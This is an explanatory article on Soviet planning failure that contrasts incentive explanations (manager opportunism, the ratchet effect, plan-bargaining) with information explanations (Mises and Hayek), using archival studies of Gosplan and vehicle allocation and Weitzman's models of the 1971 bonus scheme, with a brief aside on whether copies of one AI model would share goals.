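# Incentive and information explanations of Soviet planning failure

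## What are the two explanations of why Soviet planning failed?

From the late 1920s until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union had a planned economy, also called a command economy. The state owned the factories, mines and railways, and officials, rather than buyers and sellers, decided what each factory would make and who would receive it. The economy grew fast at first. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of what historians found in the Soviet archives after 1991, cites estimates that real output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled, leaving much less for ordinary people to consume. After the Second World War, growth was disappointing, which increasingly worried the country's leaders.

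"Failure" here means that the system wasted much of its resources in the same few ways for decades, while its leaders knew about the waste and could not stop it. It does not mean that the factories stood idle. The first serious attempt at reform came in 1932, only a few years after the first five-year plan began.

Economists have explained the failure of Soviet planning in two ways. The incentive explanation is that factory managers had good reasons to hide, lie and hoard. The information explanation is that no central office could have gathered and used the knowledge it needed, even if its subordinates had been honest. The two explanations are compatible, and most specialists accept some of both but still disagree about what would have fixed the problem.

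### Who gave orders to whom

The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, was at the top of the Soviet system. It had about ten members in the 1930s, and Joseph Stalin dominated it from roughly 1932 until his death in 1953. It had its own small staff, some 230 specialists in the early 1930s, and took advice from Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, which the government had set up in 1921 to draw up a single plan for the whole economy. Gosplan employed about 900 specialists. It drew up aggregate plans and reported to the leadership, but it ran no factories.

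The ministries did that. Each ministry (called a "people's commissariat" before 1946) managed a branch of industry, such as heavy or light industry, usually through intermediate offices that each oversaw a group of plants. Regional authorities supervised other producers. The lowest level was the enterprise, a factory or mine whose director answered to the office above.

Orders went down this chain and reports went up it, but almost nothing was supposed to pass directly between enterprises. A tractor works that needed steel had no regular right to order it from a steel mill. It sent a request up the chain, and if all went well, the mill eventually received an instruction to supply the steel. Gregory and Harrison stress how odd this is, since dealings between producers are the basis of specialisation in any economy. Directors made such deals anyway, without permission, and in one case the payment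 was a suitcase full of cigarettes.

### Targets and supplies

A plan target was the quantity that an enterprise was legally obliged to produce in a given period, measured in tons, units or rubles' worth of goods. *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory 2003) quotes at length a letter of 2 September 1936 from Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's deputies, about the targets set by the Politburo. For the last quarter of the year, the Politburo had set industrial output at 19.7 billion rubles, 17.3 percent above the previous quarter. It had also fixed the number of railway cars to load each day (91,000) and the amounts of sugar and vodka that would go on sale. The ministries were then to propose tasks for every intermediate office and enterprise, down to a detailed assortment of goods of proper quality.

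Somebody has to turn an output figure of 19.7 billion rubles into particular tractors, bolts and bales of cloth, and each step down the chain makes the figure more specific. Soviet and Western textbooks described the result as one consistent document for each enterprise, covering its output, inputs, finances, technology and labour. Historians who have since read the working files found that the plans were much more provisional.

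Supplies came through the same chain. A factory with money could not count on buying steel, because it also needed an allocation. For the most important goods, planners drew up material balances. A balance for steel listed its sources (current production, stocks, imports) and its users, and planners adjusted the entries until the two sides matched. In the early 1930s, Gosplan's fullest set of balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

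The "uses" side of the table matters most here. Planners could count the output of a few hundred steel mills with some effort, but they learned how much steel a given factory needed mainly from the factory itself.

### Pay and punishment

A director's income depended on the plan. According to Granick (1978), the authorities judged enterprise directors by "success indicators", of which output mattered most for most of the period, and paid them bonuses accordingly. Officials in the administrative offices above them had no comparable scheme. Directors therefore had the strongest personal stake in the targets, and they also knew the most about whether their factories could meet them.

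People who failed could lose much more than a bonus. Stalin liked to make a named official responsible for each task so that he had someone to blame. The law of 26 June 1940 made it a crime for a worker to miss as little as twenty minutes of work without permission, and for a manager to fail to report it. The government dropped the law in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death.

Even under Stalin, punishment was only loosely tied to performance. Plans changed so often, and supplies fell short so regularly, that directors had to break rules to produce anything. Their superiors knew this and usually let it pass, but could still punish a scapegoat for doing what everyone did. Directors therefore had reason to want spare steel and workers, a target comfortably below what the plant could produce, and friends among their superiors.

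### What needs explaining

Shortage was the failure every citizen knew. Shops ran out of goods, queues formed, and factories waited on each other for parts. Managers who could not get materials when they needed them hoarded stocks, machines and workers they had no current use for, which left less for everyone else.

Quality suffered because targets set in tons or units did little to measure it. Directors favoured whatever was easy to make and rushed production at the end of the month or quarter to meet their targets. On a larger scale, prisoners finished the canal between the White Sea and the Baltic on time and on budget in the early 1930s, but its serious construction flaws came to light only afterwards.

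Building projects more often had the opposite problem of not getting finished. Ministries and regions competed to start new projects, which spread money and cement too thinly to complete them. Stalin complained about this at a meeting in 1947, where he called the plan inflated and wanted money to go only to projects that could come into use.

False figures are harder to detect from outside, because convincing ones look like true ones. Soviet officials used the word *pripiski* for recording output that nobody had produced, and Stalin often worried in his letters about plans that his officials had fulfilled only on paper.

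Soviet firms were also slow to innovate. Introducing a new machine or process stopped production while workers learned to use it, and any gain came later. A director whose bonus depended on the current quarter's output had little reason to introduce one.

The previous sentence already leans towards one of the two explanations, which is easy to do without noticing. Most of the failures above can be explained by selfish managers, but most can also be explained by a lack of information.

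### The information explanation

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920, before there was a Soviet planned economy. He argued that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and without prices a planner cannot tell whether one way of making a thing costs society more than another. His younger colleague Friedrich Hayek shifted the emphasis to knowledge. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it changes before anyone could report it. Market prices let people act on each other's knowledge without first collecting it in one place.

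Neither argument depends on planners having bad intentions. Gregory and Harrison point out that both sides in this early debate assumed a central board of technicians who wanted the best for society and dealt directly with the enterprises. This assumption makes the information explanation powerful, because it predicts trouble even when planners mean well. The assumption also left out a good deal. In Gregory and Harrison's judgement, the regime that the archives reveal was indifferent to calculation and preoccupied with deterring its enemies.

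Hayek fits partly on both sides. His *Road to Serfdom* (1944) was about who ends up in power in a planned economy and why such a person cannot bind himself by fixed rules. Gregory credits the book with starting the controversy's shift from information and pricing towards rent seeking, which is effort spent on getting a bigger share of wealth rather than creating more of it.

### The incentive explanation

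The other account began with two American studies of what Soviet factory directors did day to day, David Granick's *Management of the Industrial Firm in the USSR* (1954) and Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). According to a reviewer of Berliner's later book, *Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, Granick relied entirely on Soviet documents, while Berliner drew heavily on former Soviet citizens living as displaced persons in Germany.

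Soviet documents had passed a censor, and people who had left the country might have had scores to settle. But the two sources have different biases, so the picture they share carries some weight. Directors had a good deal of freedom in how they carried out instructions, and they used it. Berliner's informants described managers who hid spare capacity, hoarded materials and labour, neglected customers' needs, and sent agents to get supplies from other plants through personal connections. All of this was against the spirit of the plan, and much of it against the letter, but it was sensible behaviour for the individual director.

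Economists later developed a general theory of such situations, called principal–agent economics. A *principal* (here the ministry) depends on an *agent* (the director) who knows things the principal does not and wants something different. Economists use the theory to study what the agent will do with that advantage, and which rewards or checks would bring his conduct closer to what the principal wants. Gregory and Harrison credit Granick and Berliner with uncovering "massive principal–agent problems".

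Missing information doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because every principal–agent problem involves it. A factory director, for example, could hide steel only because the ministry could not see into his storeroom. The explanations differ on why planners lacked the information. The incentive explanation is that the people who had it did not want to share it, while the information explanation is that sharing it would not have been enough to give planners the knowledge they needed.

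### The shared-goal test

We can classify each failure with a shared-goal test: would it still have happened if every participant had sincerely wanted the same result? An *incentive problem* arises because the people who hold the information or do the work want something different from what the planner wants, so it would disappear if they shared the planner's goal. An *information problem* would remain even then, because knowledge is scattered, late, hard to express or too much work to process.

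Soviet factories commonly asked for more supplies than they needed. A factory that needed 1,000 tons of steel to meet its target might ask for 2,000. The obvious explanation is that the director was lying because he wanted an easy year, a safe bonus and spare steel to barter. If he had shared the planner's goals, he would have had no reason to ask for more than he needed. On this explanation, the problem was purely one of incentives.

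Suppose the ministry expects directors to inflate their requests and cuts every request in half. A director who needs 1,000 tons gets them if he asks for 2,000, but if he asks for 1,000, he gets 500 and misses his target. Even a director who cares only about the success of the national plan should therefore double his figure, because the true figure would mislead the ministry. A shared goal is not enough to solve this problem, because the director and the ministry also need to know that they share it, and that is a piece of information.

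Even if there is no haggling, because the director is honest and knows the ministry believes him, he may still ask for more than 1,000 tons. Deliveries come late, some of the steel will be the wrong grade, and the ministry may change his target in March. Some reserve is reasonable, but the right amount depends on how badly other factories need the same steel, which he cannot see. The ministry can see the other requests, but it does not know the state of his machines. Without a price that rises when steel is scarce, neither has a quick way to compare the value of a ton in his storeroom with that of a ton somewhere else.

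By this test, the request is partly an incentive failure and partly an information failure. Most of the extra 1,000 tons would probably disappear if everyone wanted the same thing and knew it, but some reserve would remain. That reserve would probably shrink too, since deliveries came late partly because other factories were hoarding. How large it would be is hard to work out by reasoning alone, and it will differ from one failure to the next.

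The two explanations imply different remedies. Better bonuses, better inspectors or more sincere socialists might have fixed a failure that was mainly an incentive problem. They would have done little if the problem was mainly one of information, because the remedy then had to change what people could know or who made the decision.

### Why the question has come back

For most of the twentieth century, the shared-goal test was a thought experiment, because no government could staff an economy with people who all wanted the same thing, though several tried. AI makes the test less hypothetical. A developer who has trained one model can run many copies of it at once, each with its own task and context. These copies might share a goal more fully than the employees of a Soviet ministry did, since they would have no careers to protect or bonuses to earn.

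If copies of one AI model shared a goal, an organisation made up of them would avoid whatever part of the Soviet trouble came from conflicting interests, but the rest would remain. A copy running a steel mill would not have the information a copy in the tractor works had just obtained unless something passed it on, and someone would still have to decide which of them got the steel. Whether copies of one model do share a goal is a separate, empirical question.

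## How were Soviet plans actually made?

Until 1991, outsiders knew Soviet planning from published plans, official textbooks and the memories of people who had worked in factories. They knew almost nothing about how ministers and planners dealt with each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, historians could read the secret minutes, drafts and letters that those officials had written for their own use. The survey by Gregory and Harrison covers the first decade or so of research using these records, which deals with the years up to 1953.

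### Plans that stayed drafts

The law obliged an enterprise to fulfil its plan, but nearly every plan the historians found was labelled "draft" or "preliminary". The historian Andrei Markevich reported in 2003 that searches of the ministries' archives had turned up only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

A draft plan was an informal agreement that almost any superior could change later. A factory usually received a few output assignments about halfway through the period they covered. Its targets for cost and productivity came afterwards, when somebody needed figures for the report. At a meeting in December 1946, industrial ministers complained one after another about this. The aviation industry minister told his colleagues, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times."

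Long-term plans changed just as much. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* compares five drafts of the five-year plan for 1951–55. The first, from June 1950, called for investment to grow by 90 percent over the period. The next three put the figure at 105, 113 and 94 percent, and the last at 60 percent. In November 1931, a few weeks before the year began, the Politburo cut the 1932 target for pig iron from 17 million tons to 9 or 10 million.

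Stalin did not see this as a breakdown. He wrote in 1937 that only bureaucrats believe planning ends once a plan exists. The leaders prized what they called "resource mobility", the power to move trucks or steel at short notice, and a final plan would have limited that power.

Even a planner with perfectly honest subordinates would have to revise plans when a harvest failed or a new factory opened late, so revision is not in itself a failure. But Soviet superiors also revised plans because somebody had come to Moscow and asked. Both kinds of revision gave directors another reason to hoard and to say little about it.

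### What Gosplan did

Gregory and Harrison conclude that, at least under Stalin, Gosplan was important but not powerful and tried to limit what power it had. Textbooks used to describe it as the body that ran the economy.

Gosplan's staff had learned to be careful. In 1929, Stalin made clear that he had no interest in balances that restricted his freedom of action, and a purge of Gosplan followed. One planning official remarked that specialists were admitting in the corridors that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. After the purge, Gosplan drew up highly aggregated plans and refused to say which factory should supply which customer, leaving this "syndicate work," as it called it, to the ministries.

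Gosplan was also understaffed. Its department for energy and electrification, one of its most important, had thirty employees, and the head of its chemicals section complained that he had too few workers to settle even one question. According to Gregory, each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000 employees.

Stalin kept Gosplan because he needed someone to tell him the truth. He held his ministers responsible for results, so he did not trust them to report those results accurately. Gosplan's leaders were responsible only for reporting honestly. This was a sensible answer to a principal–agent problem because it separated the people who did the work from the people who measured it.

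Gosplan was only partly reliable as a source of information, because most of its figures came from the producers themselves and it could check them only by occasional audits. Officials who were honest with Stalin also put themselves in danger. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan in the 1940s, was unusual in disagreeing with Stalin openly. Stalin complained that his other associates settled their differences before they came to see him. "They understand that I can't know everything," he said, and he thought they wanted him as a rubber stamp. When Stalin tried to cut the investment budget from 60 to 40 billion rubles in December 1947, Voznesensky persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and the final figure was 55 billion. Voznesensky's colleagues later turned Stalin against him, and Stalin had him shot.

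### The dictator's curse

Out of caution, Gosplan passed decisions upwards, and officials elsewhere were just as cautious. On 5 March 1932, the Politburo met with 69 people present and 171 items on the agenda. An eight-hour meeting would have left less than three minutes for each item. In 1934, a typical year, Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings, the equivalent of more than 200 eight-hour days.

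Stalin and the Politburo made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year in the 1930s. Many concerned minor matters, such as individual permits for foreign travel, the sites of monuments and the price of vegetables in Moscow. A request for a cut in timber supplies worth a fraction of one percent of output required a special commission that included the chairman of Gosplan.

Gregory calls this the "dictator's curse". Stalin could overrule any decision and punished people for bad ones, so the safest course for a subordinate was to pass decisions up. In September 1933, Stalin angrily complained to his colleagues that paperwork was piling up to his chest and told them to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he berated them for not following his distribution of tractors exactly.

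The Politburo missed some large decisions. It insisted on approving a list of major building projects, but many entries had no cost estimate, and the ministries and regions largely chose how to spend their investment funds. One result was the Baikal–Amur railway, which remained unfinished for forty years.

Fear caused much of this overload. Officials who shared Stalin's aims and did not expect to be blamed could have set the price of vegetables without him. But they could not have settled rival claims to the same steel on their own, and the Politburo was one of the few bodies that considered such claims together.

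### Bargaining over a plan

Each ministry negotiated its plan with the planners, a process historians call plan-bargaining. The ministry knew far more than the planners did. It wanted a low target and generous supplies, and it had several ways to get them.

Ministries could begin by telling Gosplan as little as possible. They sent in their proposals at the last minute, partly because they expected changes and did not want to do the work twice, and they tried not to show Gosplan the plans of individual enterprises. In April 1933, Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years. This may have suited them, since a producer was best off with no plan or with one so general that it left him the real decisions.

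Ministries withheld figures from Gosplan and the financial authorities on grounds of national security. Arms producers refused to reveal their costs even to the defence ministry, their own customer, claiming that the information was too sensitive to share. These excuses were plausible because the leadership itself kept so much secret. Between 1930 and 1941, the government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, of which over 5,000 were known to only a handful of people. The rules on secrecy were themselves especially secret, which sometimes made them hard to enforce. Secrecy could also leave officials who were not hiding anything unaware of decrees that affected them.

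The ministry then proposed a target to Gosplan. It often kept this target modest and quietly gave its factories a tougher one, so that the ministry as a whole could still succeed if some of them fell short. Hiding this margin was opportunism. A loyal minister might also have wanted one as a precaution, just as an honest director wants some spare steel, but he would have told Gosplan about it.

Ministries inflated their requests for supplies. In the early 1930s, when Soviet factories had just begun to mass-produce cars and trucks, the Ministry of Heavy Industry asked for 40,000 vehicles, the entire output planners expected from its factories. When Gosplan challenged the request, the ministry cut it to 16,000. The Ministry of Agriculture cut its request from 22,000 to 16,000. Gosplan complained that neither figure was related to investment plans or the amount of freight to be moved, and told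 ministries to stop sending in "sloppy and unjustified requests".

*The Wheels of A Command Economy* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2001), a study of how the state distributed trucks, found that applicants had to weigh the size of a request against its chance of success. A large request risked outright rejection. A small one was more likely to succeed, but an applicant who got everything he had asked for could no longer blame a missed target on a lack of trucks. Modest requests could also fail. The Bashkir Republic said that its gold-mining plan for 1932 required 140 trucks, of which it had received 12 by November. It asked for 40 more and got none.

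### Planning "by feel"

Planners knew that the requests were inflated, but not by how much. Soviet handbooks prescribed engineering norms, such as the amount of steel needed for one tractor. But the supply offices made their first allocations before anyone had compiled such norms, and even in 1940 there were no standard norms for vehicles. Applicants who calculated their needs used simple ratios, such as the tons of gravel to be moved divided by the tons one truck could carry, and did not consider cost.

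Officials therefore relied on experience and guesswork. One of them explained that his office would give 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reverse the figures in the next quarter to see what happened. "We do this on the basis of feel," he said. Varying the allocation and watching the result is reasonable when nobody's figures are reliable, but he would have learned more if fewer other things had changed in the same quarter.

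Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, once asked how his enterprises could receive half of the supplies they had requested and still fulfil their production programmes. An official answered that he had wondered about this too. He had found that the factories had met 102 percent of their plan with 40 percent of the supplies, and supposed that they had used up stocks from the year before. But the previous year's figures were 103 percent and 40 percent, and he could not find the report for the year before that.

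The obvious explanation is that the factories had asked for more than twice what they needed. They might also have had easy targets, bought materials outside the plan, or made less than they reported. Each explanation would call for a different response, and the minister could not tell which was true, even though the factories were his own. Dishonest requests had created the problem, and his office's records were too limited for him to solve it.

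Honest requests would not have given the planners everything they lacked. The office that set official prices for metal products, in the same ministry's metals administration, had three employees. No factory director gained from the office being so small, and three people probably could not have kept up with a whole industry's costs even if every mill had reported truthfully.

### Who got the trucks

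Lazarev and Gregory compared requests, successive drafts and final allocations of vehicles from 1932 to 1937. They chose vehicles because these should have been easy to plan. There were only a few models and a few factories, and the state never distributed more than 160,000 vehicles a year in this period. A commission of three top leaders, headed by the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made the decisions.

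Their fullest example is the first quarter of 1932. Gosplan first divided 500 cars among the users. Two weeks into the quarter, it expected only 212 and spread the cuts across the users. Molotov's commission then changed the allocation to favour the users it cared about most. It raised the army from 41 cars to 48 and large-scale industry from 20 to 32, and cut a group of smaller republics from 20 to none. When the outlook improved to 301 cars, the commission promised 22 to Moscow and 30 to Leningrad.

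In the end, the factories and importers delivered 242 cars, and the supply organisation that scheduled the deliveries decided who would go short. That organisation belonged to large-scale industry, which received all 50 of the cars it had been promised. Moscow got fewer than half of the cars it had been promised, and Leningrad got a fifth.

For several quarters in 1933 and 1934, the government also experimented with letting that organisation draft a complete distribution plan alongside Gosplan's. In the third quarter of 1933, the organisation proposed to give its own ministry 17.6 percent of the vehicles. A year later it proposed 51.1 percent. The final plan gave the ministry 12.2 percent, and the government stopped asking the organisation for drafts. This is an unusually clear case of opportunism, because Gosplan's planners, who did not stand to gain, worked on the same problem at the same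 time and reached a very different answer.

The leaders also disrupted their own plans. In February 1933, the Politburo gave 525 of the 550 cars planned for the quarter to a commission that monitored the harvest. By 1940, about a quarter of all vehicles were allocated by special decree. Organisations often resisted when the state ordered them to hand over vehicles to others. A transport company that had to give 63 trucks to the Ministry of Water Transport hid them in local branches, and six months later the ministry had none of them.

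Quarrels over new vehicles subsided during the 1930s. Users received 15 percent of the vehicles they asked for in 1932, about half by the end of 1934 and 88 percent in the second quarter of 1937. Output had risen from about 4,000 vehicles a quarter to 40,000, but Lazarev and Gregory doubt that this fully explains the change, because requests could have grown as fast as output. They think users learned that each new allocation would start from the last one, and stopped making requests that had no chance of being met.

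By late 1933, the drafts from Gosplan and from the producer usually correlated with the final allocation at more than 0.95. These figures overstate the agreement. In the third quarter of 1934, the producer claimed half of all vehicles for its own ministry, yet its draft still had a correlation of 0.956 with the final allocation.

Planners could meet most requests and still allocate vehicles inefficiently. Gregory and Harrison describe the initial division of vehicles as essentially random, and planners who started from it each time carried its mistakes forward. A user who had too few trucks in 1932 would learn to ask for too few in 1937, and the files would then show that he had received nearly everything he asked for.

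### Loyalty or output?

Molotov's commission also gave out vehicles directly, outside the quarterly plans, and anyone could write in to ask for one. *Commissars and cars* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2003) covers 557 civilian petitions from 1933, 92 percent of those that survive. It records how many vehicles each applicant wanted and received, what kind of organisation he represented, who supported him and what reasons he gave.

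They tested two accounts of how the commission chose. In the economic one, the commission wanted as much useful output as possible. It should therefore have favoured petitioners who promised more output per vehicle (*E*/*R*, where *E* is the promised output and *R* the number of vehicles), especially if Gosplan or a superior vouched for the claim. In the political one, the commission gave vehicles as gifts to those whose loyalty mattered. It could do this because the state sold vehicles far below what people would have paid.

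The political account of vehicle allocation fitted the data well, but the economic account did not. Support from a political patron helped to predict whether a request was approved. Economic arguments did not, and their estimated effects were the opposite of what the economic account predicted. Party bodies made 3 percent of the requests and received 12.5 percent of the vehicles, while the timber and small-scale industries made 10.4 percent of the requests and received 2.7 percent of the vehicles.

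Another possible reason economic arguments had no effect is that the commission often did not see them. An adviser named Gorbachev, probably no relation to the later Soviet leader, handled most of the petitions. He typically underlined the applicant's name, the number of vehicles and sometimes the intended use, but often did not pass on detailed calculations. A very small staff might therefore explain part of the result. It does not explain why patrons mattered so much, and the staff was small because the leaders wanted it small. Still, the regressions cannot distinguish a commission that ignored economic reasons from one that had no time to read them.

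The two authors also stress that this was a small part of the supply. Most vehicles were allocated through the quarterly plans, where the heads of the favoured branches were members of the leadership and political and economic motives are much harder to tell apart.

### Opportunism or overload?

Specialists who have read the same files emphasize different causes. Gregory and Harrison write that the archives illustrate Hayek's problem, since leaders could not gather or process the information they needed to make good decisions. Lazarev and Gregory, in their study of the quarterly plans, argue that Hayek and Mises had only part of the explanation. In their view, the chain of command itself led people to conceal what they were doing, and stricter controls made them conceal more.

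The evidence for opportunism is strongest where the same people gave different figures to different audiences, or dropped a figure as soon as someone questioned it. The ministries' double targets and the request for 40,000 vehicles both fit this description. The evidence for overload is strongest where nobody profited from the problem, as with the missing norms and the three-person price office. Much of the other evidence supports both explanations. Stalin's agenda was long partly because officials were afraid and partly because so many claims could be settled only at the top. Secrecy protected ministries that wanted to hide something, but it also hampered the rest.

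These files don't show how large the second part would have been on its own. Every planner in them worked with figures that somebody had reason to distort, so there is no honest Soviet ministry to use for comparison.

### The limits of the archives

The records are richest for the years up to 1953. Russia still protects secrets from the 1960s onwards, and the presidential and security service archives are largely closed to outsiders. Even for the 1930s, the files of the Ministry of Heavy Industry, which made the vehicles, did not survive intact, so historians cannot follow its choices about whom to supply.

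Much research has also appeared since Gregory and Harrison wrote. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, count more than eighty papers on Russian and Soviet economic history in general economics journals in the second half of the 2010s, compared with four in the first half of the 1990s. They attribute part of the growth to newly digitised data and better statistical methods. The older regressions, such as the one on vehicle petitions, are therefore the findings most likely to change.

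Officials also wrote these documents to get something or to avoid blame, and better methods will not remove that difficulty. A petitioner who predicted disaster was trying to get a truck, and the minister who complained in 1946 that his plan kept changing was also preparing an excuse for missing it.

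## Why did managers hide what their factories could do?

Ministries bargained with Gosplan over one plan at a time, but a factory director also had to think about the next one. Planners seldom worked out from scratch what a factory could make. Instead they used a rule of thumb, which Gregory and Harrison define as setting the next target at the previous result plus an arbitrary increment. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level". Igor Birman, an economist who had worked in Soviet planning before he emigrated, described the practice in 1978.

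Officials used past results to set more than output targets. One supply official said his office worked "partially on the basis of historical material". Workers' piece-rate norms, the amount a worker had to make for standard pay, were also based on them, unless somebody set the norms "by eye".

A director who beat his target got a bonus this year and a harder target next year. If he expected this, he had a reason to produce less than he could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

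### Three years in one factory

Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year and its first target is 80. The director earns 1 ruble for each unit above the target and loses 1 ruble for each unit below it. Each unit beyond 80 takes effort that he values at half a ruble. The planner raises the target to the best output so far and never lowers it.

If the director makes 100 units in the first year, he earns 20 rubles for 10 rubles' worth of effort, a net gain of 10. But his target is now 100, so the same effort earns no bonus in the second and third years, leaving him with a net loss of 10 rubles each year. Going back to 80 would be worse, because missing the target by 20 units would cost him 20 rubles.

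The manager does better by waiting until the third year to show what the factory can do, because the example ends there.

| Output in the three years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Director's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | +10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 80, 100, 100 | 0 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 80, 80, 100 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The planner gets 260 units instead of 300 and believes for two years that the factory can make only 80. A director who expected to leave after a year would do best to make 100 units immediately and leave his successor with the higher target.

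Martin Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled the same choice over many years, with chance affecting output. Suppose there is no final year, and each year the planner closes a fraction *λ* of the gap between output and target, so that the target can fall as well as rise. The director values next year's money less than this year's, by a discount rate *r*. An extra unit brings him the bonus *b* now but raises every later target, by less each year, so in total it is worth only *b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*) to him. With a bonus of 1 ruble, a discount rate of 10 percent and a planner who closes half of the gap each year, the unit is worth about 17 kopecks. A director who values the extra effort at 50 kopecks will not make it.

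If targets can be lowered, a director facing an unreachable one may also be tempted to miss it by a wide margin, in the hope of an easier one next time.

### A bonus for telling the truth

Directors also understated their capacity before the year began, in order to get a low target. In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus meant to stop this. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) analyses how it worked.

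Planners needed honest forecasts as well as high output because, as Weitzman argues, a planned economy has to know in advance roughly who will make what. If a steel mill falls short, the factories that counted on its steel suffer, and if it makes too much, the surplus is almost worthless because nobody has planned to use it. Abolishing targets and paying directors for whatever they made would have been simpler, but it would not have given planners those forecasts.

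Under the new rules, the planner first proposed a target and a bonus fund for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and the fund rose or fell by a fixed sum for each unit of difference. At the end of the year, the enterprise received an extra bonus for each unit above its chosen target and lost part of its bonus for each unit below it.

Suppose the planner proposes 80 units and a fund of 160 rubles to the factory that can make 100. The fund grows by 2 rubles for each unit the director adds to his promise and by 1 ruble for each unit the factory makes above it. It shrinks by 3 rubles for each unit the factory falls short. If he promises 80 units and the factory makes 100, the fund is 160 rubles plus 20, or 180. If he promises 100, it is 200. If he promises 120, the fund rises to 240 rubles, but the factory falls 20 units short and loses 60, leaving 180.

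The manager would earn most by promising exactly what his factory could make, whatever its capacity. If it can make 100 units, each unit he adds to his promise up to 100 earns 2 rubles instead of 1. Each unit he adds beyond 100 brings in 2 rubles and costs 3. The planner doesn't have to know the capacity, only to set the rate for unpromised output below the rate for promised output, and the penalty above it. The Soviet instructions required a difference of at least 30 percent in each case. Economists call rules like these incentive compatible, because each participant does best by telling the truth and following instructions.

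Directors seldom know exactly how much they will be able to produce. Weitzman showed that a director who wants the largest average bonus should choose his promise so that his chance of meeting it equals (penalty − promise rate) / (penalty − rate for extra output). With the rates above, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, so he promises an output that he is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the penalty were 5 rubles, he would promise less and have a three-in-four chance of meeting it.

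Choosing good rates is much harder than ranking them. The rates for promised and extra output should reflect what a promised unit and an unexpected unit are worth to the economy, and the penalty should reflect the damage a missing unit does. Weitzman saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed this. To set the rates properly, they would have had to know what a ton of steel was worth to all its users, which no single director could have told them, however honest he was.

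### Honesty and the following year

The calculation changes if the planner raises each year's proposed target to the best output so far. The bonus, the half-ruble cost of effort, the three-year period and the 160-ruble fund stay the same.

An honest director promises and makes 100 units in the first year and gains 190 rubles after the cost of his effort. In each of the next two years the planner proposes 100 units for the same 160 rubles, so the director gains 150 each year, for a total of 490. A director who promises and makes only 80 units for two years gains 160 rubles each year, then tells the truth in the third year and gains 190, for a total of 510. In any single year the director gains most by telling the truth, but over the three years he gains more by hiding what his factory can do.

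Soviet officials were supposed to set the targets for all five years at the start of a five-year plan and leave them unchanged, so that a good result in the first year could not raise the target for the second. Weitzman thought this made the problem considerably less acute but did not remove it, because enterprises still expected good results to bring them heavier burdens eventually. He published in 1976, when enterprises were still changing over to the new system, and withheld final judgement.

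In later lecture notes, Grigoriadis is more critical, writing that the scheme did not work in practice because planners would set a higher target in the next period. Lecture notes are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but the reason is plausible, since the scheme depended on directors believing that planners would not raise the targets.

### Why the centre could not promise

In the three-year example, the planner would have done better to keep the target at 80. The director would have made 100 units every year, 300 in all, and the planner would have paid him 60 rubles in bonuses. Under the ratchet, the planner got 260 units and paid 20 rubles, so the extra 40 units would have cost 40 rubles.

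But once the director makes 100 units in the first year, the planner knows the factory can do it. He can then raise the target to 100, get the same output for the next two years, and save the 40 rubles. Even a selfless planner will be tempted, since he could spend the money on something else the country needs. The director can foresee this, so he doesn't believe the promise and doesn't make the 100 units.

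Little stopped Soviet planners from raising targets for factories that did well. The instructions for the 1971 bonus contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes when some enterprises' bonus funds grew much larger than others'. A director who did conspicuously well was therefore likely to attract the attention he feared. No one could hold the planners to their word, either. Under Stalin, according to Gregory and Harrison, the leadership preferred that enterprises settle even their agreements with one another by appealing to superiors rather than to the courts. A factory whose ministry had raised its target probably had no court to hear its complaint.

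The problem also arises without a dictatorship, though a dictatorship makes it worse. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that private organisations often cannot commit themselves either. Contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee everything, so somebody has to be left to decide some things later, and that person can use whatever the other side has revealed in the meantime.

In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) modelled a planner who makes no promise about future bonuses, and both sides know this. A firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a bonus, the firm chooses its output, and the planner infers what he can from that output before making a new offer for a second period.

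A productive firm can lose income by revealing what it can do. To keep an unproductive firm working, the planner must pay enough to cover its high costs. A productive firm on the same terms has lower costs and keeps the difference, but only while the planner thinks it may be unproductive. Once its output shows that it is productive, the planner can offer terms that leave it with nothing extra.

Freixas and colleagues found that a firm may hide or reveal its productivity, depending on the circumstances. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may have to offer a first-period bonus that would be wasteful if there were no second period, because the firm wants compensation for what it will lose once the planner knows its productivity. Neither side makes a mistake in this model, so cleverer planners would still have had to either stay ignorant or pay for the information.

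### Evidence from factories and laboratories

Some of the evidence that Soviet managers hid spare capacity comes from interviews. Berliner's informants could explain why managers did this, but they could not say how much output the economy lost.

The archives confirm that officials based new targets on past output. Gregory and Harrison also count this practice among the reasons Soviet industry was slow to improve its technology, which makes sense if directors could expect a higher target after installing a better machine. But the files are poor evidence of how much output directors held back, because a factory that made 80 units and could have made 100 sent in the same report as one that could make only 80.

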